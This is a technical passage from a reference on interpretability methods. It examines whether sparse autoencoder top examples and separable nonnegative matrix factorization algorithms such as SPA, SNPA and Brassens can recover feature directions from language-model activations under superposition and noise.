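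Top examples can also make a unit look more specific than it is. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a GPT-2 latent that is active on about 20% of tokens. Its top examples are highly repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, but a random sample of its activations looks unrelated. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one if people look just at the top examples. They therefore divided the range from zero to each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. An annotator who didn't know which units were neurons rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

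Vision models have the same problem. Bricken and colleagues recall a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If cat faces excited it slightly more than cars did, the 20 images that activate it most could all show cats.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful study of misleading top examples. BERT is a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. The researchers used its final layer to compute one vector of 768 numbers for each of 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given neuron and collection, two annotators looked for a pattern in the 10 sentences with the highest activation. They also looked for patterns in the top 10 sentences for random directions and in random sets of 10 sentences.

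| Source of the 10 sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns differed between collections. For one neuron, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from one Wikipedia set were about events on particular dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

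The result for random directions matters most here, because there is no reason to think that a random direction is a feature, so whatever its top sentences share must come from something else. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along *any* direction often come from the same neighbourhood. In the additive model, these sentences probably share companions, and their average would then point towards the centre of the neighbourhood rather than along the direction used to rank them. Taking top examples from several collections would help, because companions specific to one collection would shrink in the average. However, the study is about neurons and vectors for whole sentences, and SAE latents may behave better.

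A shared word is another likely reason that a feature's top examples activate other features in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) used words with more than one sense to study neurons that standard scores flag as having several meanings. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron, both inputs contained the same word form. If a latent's top examples all share a word form, they also share the features for its spelling, and averaging the examples can't remove those features.

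An SAE can also create shared companions by splitting one feature into several latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two latents in an SAE for the language model Pythia-160M whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. One is active on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. The two directions had similar effects on the model's output when added to its activations. If both latents represent one underlying feature, every top example for the first also contains whatever the model represents about "the".

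### Measurements of the share

No published study appears to report what share of the activation a latent supplies on the inputs that activate it most. Zhang and Wang come closest. They define a latent's *dominance* on an input as its score divided by the total of all latents' scores, but they average it over all inputs, including those on which the latent is inactive. A latent that supplied 90% of the total whenever it was active, but was active on only one token in 100,000, would have an average dominance of 0.0009%.

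Their averages therefore mostly describe frequent latents. Across more than 600 SAEs, the 10 most frequent latents together supply a median of 7.8% of the total strength. In one extreme case, a single latent supplies 60%. Latents with high average dominance are also slightly harder to explain. In their test, a language model is given a latent's description and ranks three texts by how strongly they activate the latent, which random guessing would get right one time in six. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven types of SAE showed no significant difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that a large share indicates a clean feature.

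Zhang and Wang also report angles of 82–88 degrees between latents' directions and the activations. At those angles, a latent's direction accounts for at most 2% of an activation's squared length. They present these as angles to typical activations, so the angles could be much smaller for the inputs that activate a latent most. Activations also cluster around a common mean, which widens the angles. That mean would belong in b.

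*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) gives a more direct indication. Munigety ran GPT-2 small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and trained an SAE on the activation at the last token, where the model has to name the recipient. Fifteen latents each responded to a particular name, with scores that differed by 30 to 50 units depending on whether that person was the recipient. Together they explained 31% of the variance of the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. Even if only one of them was active on each sentence, it would explain about 31% of a typical activation, equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.56 after subtracting the mean. These latents are strong and selective, but they account for much less than the whole activation. However, the experiment covers only one type of sentence, and the variance explained over a set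 of inputs can differ from the share explained on the inputs that activate a latent most.

The best evidence that such inputs can be pure is a remark by Bricken and colleagues about DNA. They found a latent for strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and noticed that by the end of a long string it is the only active latent, so the input is pure as measured by the SAE. This makes sense, because a long DNA string has no grammar or topic for the model to represent. But the model has only one layer and the dictionary only 4,096 latents, and a larger dictionary might divide DNA strings among several latents. Ordinary language also gives a model much more to represent at each token. Even Arabic script activates several latents in the same dictionary, although not always on the same token.

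### Inputs optimized to excite one unit

Researchers can construct an input that activates a unit as strongly as possible, instead of searching existing data for one. They start from some input and repeatedly change it to raise the unit's activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention earlier work on vision models that compared images made this way with the images from a data set that activated a unit most.

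Text is harder to optimize than images because tokens can't change gradually. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) instead optimizes BERT's input vectors, without requiring them to match real tokens. The result may not correspond to any text, so it is weak evidence about whether a pure input exists in the data. *ContextBench* (2025) tests ways of editing text to activate a chosen latent. Its 205 target latents come from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model, and differ in how often they are active, how varied their vocabulary is, and how much they depend on context.

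Maximizing a latent's score doesn't necessarily make an input purer. If one could choose any activation of a fixed length, the highest-scoring one would point exactly along the latent's encoder direction, so it would look pure regardless of how the network works. With real text, the score also rises when the directions of other active features overlap with the latent's. For example, an input with only feature i active, at strength 40, scores 40. Adding ten other features at strength 20, each with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to feature i's direction v_i but perpendicular to each other, raises the score to 60 and lowers the activation's cosine similarity with v_i from 1 to 0.71. Maximizing the score would therefore favour the mixture, so a search for pure inputs would have to maximize cosine similarity instead.

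Shortening existing examples may work better. To explain latents automatically, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* takes texts that activate a latent and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces individual tokens with padding to see which ones matter. This removes context that the latent doesn't need, which may switch off some other latents too, but the effect on them is hard to predict. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that adding an adjective to a noun can switch off many active latents, so deleting a word may switch some on.

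### Starting from a latent already found

All of these methods have to start from a latent, whereas separability would let an algorithm work from the data alone. If the latent's direction is wrong, its top examples may still seem to confirm it. For example, if a latent has absorbed a parent feature, its top examples contain both features. If the two features have similar strengths and the other active features average out, the average of those examples matches the latent's direction almost perfectly. Coherent top examples don't validate the direction either, since the random directions in BERT had coherent top examples as often as the neurons did.

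The latent only determines which inputs enter the average, so the procedure isn't completely circular. If a latent's encoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with v_i but the latent still selects the 100 inputs from the averaging example, their average has a similarity of 0.996 and is a better estimate of the feature. There is often room for such a correction, since Zhang and Wang found angles of 24–50 degrees between a latent's encoder direction and its decoder direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. If the average of the top examples differs from the decoder direction, either the examples share other active features or the latent is inaccurate. Averaging can refine a dictionary but can't find the features it lacks, because a feature to which no latent responds has no top examples.

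## What recovery from pure examples requires of the data

Separable factorization doesn't need a latent to start from. It finds pure inputs from the shape of the data, so it could in principle discover features that an SAE has missed. However, the proofs that it works assume more than the existence of pure inputs, and activations may not meet those other assumptions either. (Calculations in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.)

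### Edges and corners

Once b is subtracted, every noiseless activation lies in a *cone*, the set of all sums of the feature directions with nonnegative weights. With three independent directions in three dimensions, the cone is a pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base. Pure inputs lie along its three edges, and changing the strength of a pure input's feature only moves the input along its edge.

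Cutting the pyramid with a plane turns its edges into corners. To do this for nonnegative data, Gillis divides each column of X by the sum of its entries. If the columns of V also sum to one, so do the columns of H, which makes each input a weighted average of the feature directions. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the directions, here a triangle. The pure inputs are its corners, or *extreme points*, which are not averages of other points in the hull.

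Without a suitable scaling, a corner may be a mixture. Suppose two perpendicular features each have a strength between 0 and 1, and every combination occurs. The inputs fill a square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the last corner mixes both features at full strength. With n such features, there are 2^n corners, and only n of them are pure.

### Picking the corners one at a time

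The best-known method for finding the corners is the *successive projection algorithm* (SPA), which comes from chemistry. It repeats two steps:

1. Pick the longest column.
2. Remove from every column the part that lies in the direction of the picked one.

The five inputs from the first example of separability illustrate it. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 are pure, and inputs 4 and 5 are mixtures. The table gives the length of each scaled column at each stage.

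| Input | Scaled column | Length at the start | After removing input 1 | After also removing input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 5 | (0.17, 0.33, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0 |

The three pure inputs tie for the longest, so SPA can start with any of them. If it starts with input 1, inputs 2 and 3 tie in the second round. If it then picks input 2, input 3 is the longest in the last round, so SPA never picks a mixture.

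Gillis's proof starts from the fact that an average of different vectors is always shorter than the longest of them, so the longest column must be a corner. After the removal step, every column is still an average, with the same weights, of the shortened feature directions, so the argument applies again. This works as long as the directions SPA hasn't picked yet don't shrink to zero, which requires the feature directions to be linearly independent.

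SPA is fast enough to use on large datasets. It takes roughly 2dN operations per pick, so picking 512 columns from 8 billion activations of 512 neurons would take about 4 × 10^15 operations, a small computation by machine learning standards.

### The noise guarantee

Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved that SPA tolerates some noise. The bound depends on how much V can shrink or stretch a list of strengths. Let σ_min and σ_max be the smallest and largest lengths that Vh can have when h has length 1, and let κ = σ_max / σ_min. Mizutani and Tanaka (2018), in *Efficient Preconditioning for Noisy Separable NMFs by Successive Projection Based Low-Rank Approximations*, state the result with its constants. It assumes that

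- there are n ≥ 2 linearly independent feature directions, which may have negative entries,
- every feature has a column in which it is the only one active, at strength 1,
- the strengths in each column are nonnegative and add up to at most 1, and
- the noise in each column has a length of at most ε, where

ε < min(1 / (2√(n − 1)), 1/4) · σ_min / (80κ² + 1)

Then SPA's n picks correspond one to one to the n features, and each pick is within (80κ² + 1)ε of its feature's direction.

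The best case is a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, for which σ_min and κ are both 1. With 512 of them, the noise (ε) must be below 0.027% of a direction's length. If every pair of directions has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the limit drops to 0.00045%.

SPA often works with more noise than this, because the theorem covers the worst possible noise. But better proofs can't raise the limits much in general. *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (2024) shows that the error bound is asymptotically tight for three or more components, although a better bound holds for two.

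Transforming the data first can help more. In *Semidefinite Programming Based Preconditioning for More Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Vavasis (2013) fit the smallest origin-centred ellipsoid around the data, then stretch the data so that the ellipsoid becomes a sphere. This makes the feature directions nearly perpendicular. The permitted noise then depends on σ_min and n but no longer on κ, and Barbarino and colleagues describe this version as the most robust of its kind. It still requires ε to be smaller than σ_min. For instance, if V is σ_min times the identity matrix, noise of length σ_min can cancel every pure input.

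### More features than dimensions

In superposition, the feature directions are linearly dependent. Some nonzero list of strengths h (possibly with negative entries) therefore gives Vh = 0, which makes σ_min zero. The theorem's condition becomes ε < 0, which even noiseless data fail to meet, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

This limits the algorithm as well as the proof. Each pick removes one dimension from the data, so nothing is left after d picks. In *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation*, Gillis (2013) gives the example of a triangle in a plane, where SPA finds two of the three corners and stops. On the 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied, SPA could return at most 512 directions, or 0.4% of the number in their largest dictionary.

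Gillis's alternative, the *successive nonnegative projection algorithm* (SNPA), removes less at each step. For each column, it finds the closest point in the convex hull of the origin and the columns picked so far, and subtracts only that point. For example, suppose three columns have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. After SNPA picks the first, the closest point to each of the other two is the origin, so both keep their full length and SNPA can still pick them.

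SNPA's guarantee replaces σ_min with a number β that is often positive even when n exceeds d. β is the smaller of two quantities. The first is the length of the shortest remainder left when SNPA subtracts from a direction the closest point in the convex hull of the other directions and the origin. The second is the smallest distance between any two directions' remainders at any stage, divided by √2.

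For the three directions above, β is 1 and Gillis's theorem allows noise of up to 0.005% of their length. The limit is even lower when directions are similar. If a dictionary of directions of length 1 contains a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.74, like Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and "whose", β is at most 0.51, which limits the noise to 0.0004%.

β can also be zero when all directions are corners. Gillis gives the directions (4, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). SNPA picks the first because it is the longest, and the other two then have the same remainder, (0, 1). So does every average of the two, and the slightest noise can make SNPA pick a mixture.

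Another family of methods uses convex optimization to choose a few columns that can rebuild all the others. One guarantee for these methods depends on how far each feature direction is from the cone of the other directions, and this distance can be positive when n exceeds d. But these methods have N² unknowns, or about 6 × 10^19 for 8 billion activations.

### Nonnegative strengths and a known origin

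All of these methods rely on nonnegative strengths. A signed quantity such as position can be split into two features with opposite directions, but this changes which inputs are corners. Suppose that "Tuesday" always has strength 5 and that position varies from −5 to 5 along a perpendicular direction. The corners are the tokens at −5 and 5, where position is as strong as the word. The purest "Tuesday", at position 0, is the average of those two tokens, so it is not a corner. Dividing each column by its total strength would make it a corner again, but the total strength is unknown.

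The methods also require the origin, which is the activation when no feature is active. Subtracting the mean activation instead makes the activations sum to zero, so the negative of each one is the sum of all the others. Nonnegative combinations of the data then fill the entire space that the data span, and the cone has no edges. Centring therefore makes this kind of search impossible, although it is useful for averaging the top examples of a latent.

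An SAE's learned bias may be a better estimate of b, but it is trained to reduce the reconstruction error and the penalty on scores. In Dorrell's analysis, the best bias when the penalty is small is the median. The median is the right origin for a feature absent from most inputs, but for position it is somewhere in the middle of the range.

### Scaling

Dividing each column by the sum of its entries fails when entries can be negative. Take the directions v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, −0.8), whose entries sum to 1 and −0.2. Their mixture v_1 + v_2 = (1.6, −0.8) sums to 0.8. After division, the three points are (1, 0), (−3, 4) and (2, −1). They lie on a line with v_1 in the middle, so the mixture becomes a corner and the pure input v_1 looks like a mixture. A column whose entries sum to zero can't be scaled at all.

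Dividing by the sum of absolute values doesn't solve the problem. For the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), that sum is 1.4, so they become (0.43, 0.57) and (0.43, −0.57). The sum of the original directions, (1.2, 0), becomes (1, 0), which is a corner because it lies outside the line segment between the other two points.

Other weighted sums of the entries can work if they are positive for every feature direction. Such a sum exists only if all feature directions lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Linearly independent directions always do, but the directions in a large dictionary may not. For 131,072 random directions in 512 dimensions, a standard formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10^38,000 that they all lie on one side, though real feature directions aren't random. In a layer where all activations are nonnegative and b is zero, each pure input is nonnegative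 too, so the plain sum works for every feature that has a pure input.

Scaling all activations to the same length is common in SAE training, but it prevents corners from identifying pure examples. The average of two different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1, so every scaled activation is a corner, however many features it contains. SPA's first pick would also be arbitrary, because all the activations have the same length. One can still look for edges of the cone, since scaling an activation doesn't change its direction, but this again requires the directions to lie on one side of a hyperplane.

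Without scaling, SPA picks the longest activation first. In the five-input example, that is input 5, a mixture with length 3.7, whereas the pure inputs have length 1.4. In a language model, an activation with 50 perpendicular features at strength 5 has length 35, so a pure input would need a strength above 35 to be picked before it. Some activations are long for other reasons, such as the first-token activations of GPT-2 small, one of which SPA would pick first. If these activations are nearly identical, SPA wastes only one pick on them, but the removal step also takes away part of any feature that overlaps with their direction.

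Most of this trouble does not arise with satellite images. Gillis points out that each column of H then gives the share of a pixel that each material covers, so its entries add up to one without any scaling. The strengths of the features in an activation don't have to add up to any fixed total.

### Purity and noise

The counting argument and the dependence of some features on others make it doubtful that every feature has a pure input. If only near-pure inputs exist, their impurity counts as noise. Suppose an input contains 95% of one feature and 5% of another, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Its distance from the pure direction is 0.05 × √2, or about 7% of that direction's length. For 512 perpendicular features, SPA's guarantee covers noise only up to 0.027%, about 260 times less.

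Any part of an activation that the additive model doesn't explain is also noise. Munigety's SAE explained 99.7% of the variance on one type of sentence, an unusually simple case. The remaining 0.3% corresponds to an error of about 5% of a typical activation's length after centring. Some of that error may come from features that the SAE missed, so the true noise could be smaller. But it would have to be about 200 times smaller to meet even this best-case limit.

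The limit also applies to each column separately, so a single column among 8 billion violates it if that column has too much noise. A method that picks the longest column is likely to pick one like it.

Scaling makes the noise worse for short activations. Noise of length 0.1 is 1% of an activation with length 10, but 10% of one with length 1. Gillis observes that any noise can turn a column of zeros into an edge of the cone. This is a problem because the inputs most likely to be pure, those with few active features, may also be among the shortest after the background is removed.

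### Five directions in a plane

Superposition can hide pure inputs even when there is no noise and b is known. Suppose a network represents five features in a plane as unit vectors 72 degrees apart. The five vectors add to zero, so the opposite of each is the sum of the other four. Their nonnegative combinations therefore fill the whole plane, so the cone they form has no edges.

Mixtures can also look exactly like pure inputs. Features 1 and 3 are 72 degrees on either side of feature 2, so

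v_1 + v_3 = 2 cos(72°) · v_2 ≈ 0.618 · v_2

An input with features 1 and 3 at strength 1 has the same activation as an input with only feature 2 at strength 0.618. The same is true of each of the other features and its two neighbours. Choosing the explanation with the fewest features would misclassify every such mixture as a pure input.

The mixture has a total strength of 2 and the pure input has 0.618, but their activations are the same, so we can't determine the total from the activation. If we knew the total, we could divide the activation by it. The pure input would then become v_2, a corner of the pentagon, and the mixture would become 0.309 · v_2, which is inside it. With this scaling, SNPA could find all five corners in noiseless data.

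Such arrangements occur in small models. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) classifies the shapes that features form in a standard toy model of superposition, which include polygons and their higher-dimensional relatives. It illustrates its method with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. These directions also add up to zero, so the cone they generate has no edges either.

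A mixture can be mistaken for a pure feature only if the feature's neighbours on both sides are active together. Ivanov and colleagues note that features can share dimensions efficiently if they rarely or never occur together. If a network places only such features in the plane, mixtures like v_1 + v_3 are rare. The activations then lie on five separate rays, which a clustering method could find even though none is an edge.

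In a plane, a mixture of two features can produce the same direction as a third, but in higher dimensions this usually takes many more features. In d dimensions, a direction inside the cone of the others is a nonnegative combination of at most d of them, and normally about d are needed. In 512 dimensions, a mixture would therefore usually need about 512 active features to look like a pure input. If every input has far fewer, it may be possible to tell pure inputs from mixtures.

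### Sparse separable factorization

*Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, by Nadisic, Vandaele, Cohen and Gillis, uses this idea to handle more components than dimensions. It addresses *interior vertices*, components that lie inside the convex hull of the others, which ordinary separable factorization treats as mixtures.

For example, suppose the scaled data lie in a plane and three components form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). A fourth component is at (2, 1), inside the triangle. It could be a mixture of all three corners but not of two, because mixtures of two corners lie on the sides of the triangle. If we know that no input contains more than two components, (2, 1) can't be a mixture of corners. An input at (1, 0.5), halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 1), confirms this because it can't be a mixture of two corners either.

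The general condition is that the data are *k-sparse separable*, meaning that X contains a set of columns, one per component, such that every column of X is a nonnegative combination of at most k of them. This still requires a pure input for every feature, but that input no longer has to be a corner.

The algorithm, called Brassens, has four steps:

1. Run SNPA until it has found all the corners.
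2. Approximate each column as well as possible with at most k of the columns picked so far, pick the column with the largest remaining error, and repeat until no error is left. The new picks are candidates for interior vertices.
3. Discard every candidate that is a combination of at most k other picks.
4. Compute H, allowing at most k nonzero strengths per input.

The third step is necessary because a mixture of an interior vertex and a corner can have a larger error than the vertex itself, in which case the algorithm picks the mixture first.

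The paper proves two versions of a uniqueness theorem for noiseless data. The first assumes that no component is a nonnegative combination of k other *columns of the data*. Then only one set of components fits, apart from order and length, and Brassens finds it. The second rules out only combinations of k other *components*, but it also requires that the positions of the nonzero strengths be random, their values come from a continuous distribution, and k be less than the rank of the data, which is at most d. The same conclusion then holds with probability one.

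The five directions in a plane violate both assumptions for k = 2, because features 1 and 3 combine to give feature 2. A language model can more easily meet the requirement that k be less than the rank. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that about 200 features are active per token, far below the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, although their estimate is an average and k is the maximum over all inputs. The assumption of random positions is less plausible, because a feature that implies another always occurs with it.

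Computation is a much larger obstacle. The problem is NP-complete for any fixed k of at least 2. Under the first version's assumption, Brassens runs in polynomial time when k is fixed, but in the worst case the time grows as N^(k+2). Its tests on artificial data were tiny:

| Dimensions | Components | Inputs | k | Median time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 6 | 30 | 3 | 3.3 |
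| 5 | 7 | 35 | 4 | 39 |
| 6 | 8 | 40 | 5 | 396 |

Brassens found the right components every time, but each small increase in size made it more than ten times slower. Much of the difficulty is choosing which k components to use for each input. There are 56 possible sets with 8 components and k = 5, but about 10^191 with 131,072 latents and k = 50. The solver doesn't have to try every set, but its designers rely on the number of components being small.

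The paper also includes a larger test on a satellite image with 94,249 pixels. The researchers kept only three of its 162 wavelength bands so that the materials would outnumber the dimensions, and allowed two materials per pixel and an overall error of 4%. Brassens found five components in 33 seconds, including one interior vertex, and separated the materials better than SNPA. So the approach can work on real, slightly noisy data with many inputs if there are few components and k is small. The paper has no theory for noisy data, and five components in three dimensions is much less superposition than 256 latents per neuron.

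### Many nearly pure inputs

All of the methods so far estimate each feature from a single input, which makes them sensitive to noise. *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo, 2021) instead assumes that every feature has at least p nearly pure inputs. Its smoothed version of SPA finds the longest column as before, but then estimates the feature as the mean or median of the p columns that reach furthest in that direction. This resembles averaging a latent's top examples, except that the direction comes from the data rather than a trained dictionary.

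The tests used mixtures of 10 materials, with 1,000 points in 224 dimensions. In most tests, about 2.7% of the points were nearly pure for each material (more than 95% that material), so over a quarter of all points were nearly pure. Smoothing, which takes the mean or median of p points, improved the estimates when p was well chosen. If p is larger than the number of nearly pure points for a material, the mean includes mixtures and becomes unreliable, but the median still works as long as more than half of the p points are nearly pure.

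This requirement is stronger than separability and would be hard to meet for rare features. By the counting formula, if 10 features are active on average, a feature active on one token in 100,000 has only about four pure inputs in 8 billion activations. With p = 25, its estimate would come mostly from mixtures unless it had many near-pure inputs. Making p small enough for the rarest features would leave little smoothing.

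Nadisic and colleagues built on an earlier algorithm by Bhattacharyya and Kannan. Its guarantee assumes a limit on the noise across the whole data set instead of in each column, so a few very noisy columns don't invalidate it. But it also assumes that no feature direction is a linear combination of the others, so, like SPA's guarantee, it doesn't apply when n exceeds d.

### One dominant component

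A different approach requires one component to stand out on every input. *A provable SVD-based algorithm for learning topics in dominant admixture corpus* (Bansal, Bhattacharyya and Kannan, 2014) assumes that every document has a dominant topic whose weight is clearly higher than that of any other. The dominant topic doesn't need a majority of the weight. It can have 40%, for example, if each of the others has at most 30%.

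Their algorithm first uses thresholds on word frequencies to group the documents by dominant topic. It then finds the words typical of each group and averages the documents in which these words are most frequent. The average is a good estimate of the topic only if those documents are nearly pure, so the theorem also requires each topic to have a weight above 92% in at least a small share of the documents.

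Dominance is plausible for documents, since Bansal and colleagues report that standard topic models often give one topic a much higher weight than the rest. Dominance is less plausible for activations with many active features. If 50 other features are each active at strength 5, a feature must have a strength of 167 to make up 40% of the total, and 2,875 to make up 92%.

The theorem also can't apply to superposition, because it requires each topic to have its own group of *catchwords*, which are words more frequent in that topic than in any other. This is a weaker requirement than having an anchor word, since other topics may use the catchwords too and no single catchword has to be common. But no two groups can share a word, so, as with anchor words, there can't be more topics than words, or more features than neurons.

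## The case that pure examples are not needed

All the methods in the previous section need inputs on which a feature appears alone or nearly alone. But mixtures also contain information about directions, and different mixtures that share a feature can determine its direction even if it never occurs alone. (Calculations in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.)

### Where mixtures overlap

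Suppose a layer has three dimensions, with one feature along each axis, and every input contains exactly two features. The inputs (2, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 0) contain features 1 and 2, and lie in one plane through the origin. The inputs (1, 0, 2), (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) contain features 1 and 3, and lie in another. The two planes meet along the direction of feature 1. Someone who doesn't know the features can find the planes by looking for three or more inputs that lie in the same plane through the origin. Inputs that don't all contain the same two features do so only by coincidence.

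*Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) proves a general version for noiseless data with no more features than dimensions. Each input may contain all but one of the features, as long as there are enough inputs and they are well spread over the subspaces spanned by these sets of features.

The paper leaves superposition to future work, but gives an example with four features in three dimensions and two active features per input. Each of the six possible pairs of features spans a plane. Four well-chosen planes are enough to find the features, because each feature then lies where two of those planes meet.

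Knowing the directions doesn't always determine the strengths. It is sufficient for the number of active features to be below half the *spark* of V, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, directions without special alignments have a spark of 2,305, so the condition holds for up to 1,152 active features. A single pair of opposite directions, like those of many dense latents, lowers the spark to 2, and the condition then holds only when no features are active.

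### A theorem for sparse mixtures

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove a uniqueness theorem that covers superposition. They assume that X = VH exactly, without noise or an offset, and scale each column of H to length 1. They also require the following:

- No input contains more than s features, where s stays fixed as n grows.
- The average strength of a feature, on the inputs that contain it, doesn't shrink towards zero as n grows.
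- The co-occurrence rate of every pair of features is far below 1/√n.
- The cosine similarity between any two feature directions approaches zero as n grows.

The co-occurrence rate depends on which feature one starts from. If feature i is active on 1,000 inputs, feature j is active on 100,000, and both are active together on 50, the rate is 5% for i and 0.05% for j. Both rates must meet the condition.

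If two factorizations of the same data meet all these conditions, then by the theorem, the features of the second can be sorted into separate groups, one for each feature of the first. Some nonnegative combination of the directions in group i points almost exactly along v_i. The groups allow for *feature splitting*, in which a dictionary uses several directions for one feature.

Although the theorem allows for groups of features, each group must contain only one. Both factorizations meet the same conditions, so the argument also works in the other direction, and they must have the same number of features. A dictionary that splits a feature must therefore violate a condition, for example by using two latents that always occur together, so the theorem does not apply to it.

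The theorem also doesn't rule out dictionaries with high co-occurrence rates or strongly overlapping directions, and these may reproduce the activations perfectly. Training an SAE to reconstruct activations doesn't make it meet the theorem's conditions.

### Averaging out the other features

The proof averages all the inputs that contain feature i. This average contains v_i at the feature's average strength. Each other feature contributes at most its rate of co-occurrence with feature i, since no strength exceeds 1. If the directions of the n − 1 other features are nearly perpendicular, their combined squared length is at most about nρ², where ρ is the highest co-occurrence rate. When ρ is far below 1/√n, this is close to zero, so the average is close to a multiple of v_i.

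The same average can be written with the features of the second factorization. Chen and colleagues show that its large weights fall on different features for different i, which gives the separate groups.

For example, suppose there are 256 features with perpendicular directions, and each input contains three of them, chosen at random, at equal strength. Every input has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of its features. But the average of the inputs that contain feature i has a cosine similarity of 0.992 with that feature's direction, v_i, because each other feature is present in only 2/255, or 0.8%, of those inputs.

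This resembles averaging a latent's top examples, except that it uses every input with the feature. Computing this average requires already knowing which inputs have the feature, so the proof shows that the features are unique but doesn't give a way to find them.

The limit of 1/√n also seems stricter than this argument requires. An input with s features has s − 1 companions for feature i, so the companions' co-occurrence rates add up to at most s − 1, and the squares of those rates add up to at most (s − 1)ρ. If the features are equally strong, the companions therefore become negligible whenever ρ is far below 1/(s − 1), however large n is. This helps most when inputs contain few features. ρ has to be far below 0.5 with three features per input, but far below 0.02 with 51.

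### Recovery in simulations

Chen and colleagues also propose training SAEs by adjusting each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs, with different shares for different groups of latents. In one test, they used 100,000 inputs, each the sum of three features from a set of 4,096 in 128 dimensions. Their SAE recovered nearly all the features, and TopK SAEs could do about as well. SPA could have returned at most 128 directions. The test is strong evidence that an algorithm can find features in superposition without pure inputs, at least when the mixtures are small and random.

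Another simulation varied the co-occurrence rate, with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features per input. The SAE had 2,048 latents, and a feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.946. The share of recovered features fell sharply as the highest co-occurrence rate approached 1/√256, or 0.0625. Below that rate, many latents closely matched a feature, which produced a clear peak in the distribution of similarities that was absent at 0.0625.

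The collapse is consistent with the theorem, but the simulation used only one value of n, so it can't show whether the limit falls as 1/√n or stays near 6% for larger dictionaries.

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their training method recovers every feature if the directions are random and the SAE is wide enough. For features of equal strength, the required width is roughly n · (1/p)^s, where n is the number of features, s is the number present in each input, and p is the share of inputs on which each latent is active. With n = 256, p = 0.01 and s = 3, this is 256 million latents, while the simulation used 2,048. They explain the gap by noting that the proof treats latents as independent, whereas in practice a latent that has learned a feature makes others less likely to learn it. With n = 100,000, s = 50 and the same p, the formula gives about 10^105 latents, so the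 guarantee has no practical use at that scale.

The training theorem also requires features to be about equally common. In a test where half the features were rarer than the rest, the single-group version's recovery dropped considerably once the rare features were less than 30% as frequent as the common ones. The multi-group version still learned many features when the rare ones were less than 10% as frequent. In a language model, a feature active on one token in 10 million is a millionth as frequent as one active on 10% of tokens.

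### The co-occurrence limit in language models

With 100,000 features, the limit of 1/√n is about 0.003. A feature that is active on 10% of inputs and independent of the others has a co-occurrence rate of 0.1 with each of them, about 30 times the limit. Dependence between features could lower some of these rates but is unlikely to bring all of them below 0.003, because inputs with the dense feature would then have to contain, on average, less than about 3% as many other features as a typical input. If the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B correspond to features, the condition almost certainly fails in that model.

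The limit is hard to meet even without dense features. If 49 other features are active on each input that activates a given feature, then more than 15,000 different features must appear alongside it across the data to keep every rate below 0.003. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is unlikely to meet this limit, since many of its inputs would also activate features for bridges or San Francisco.

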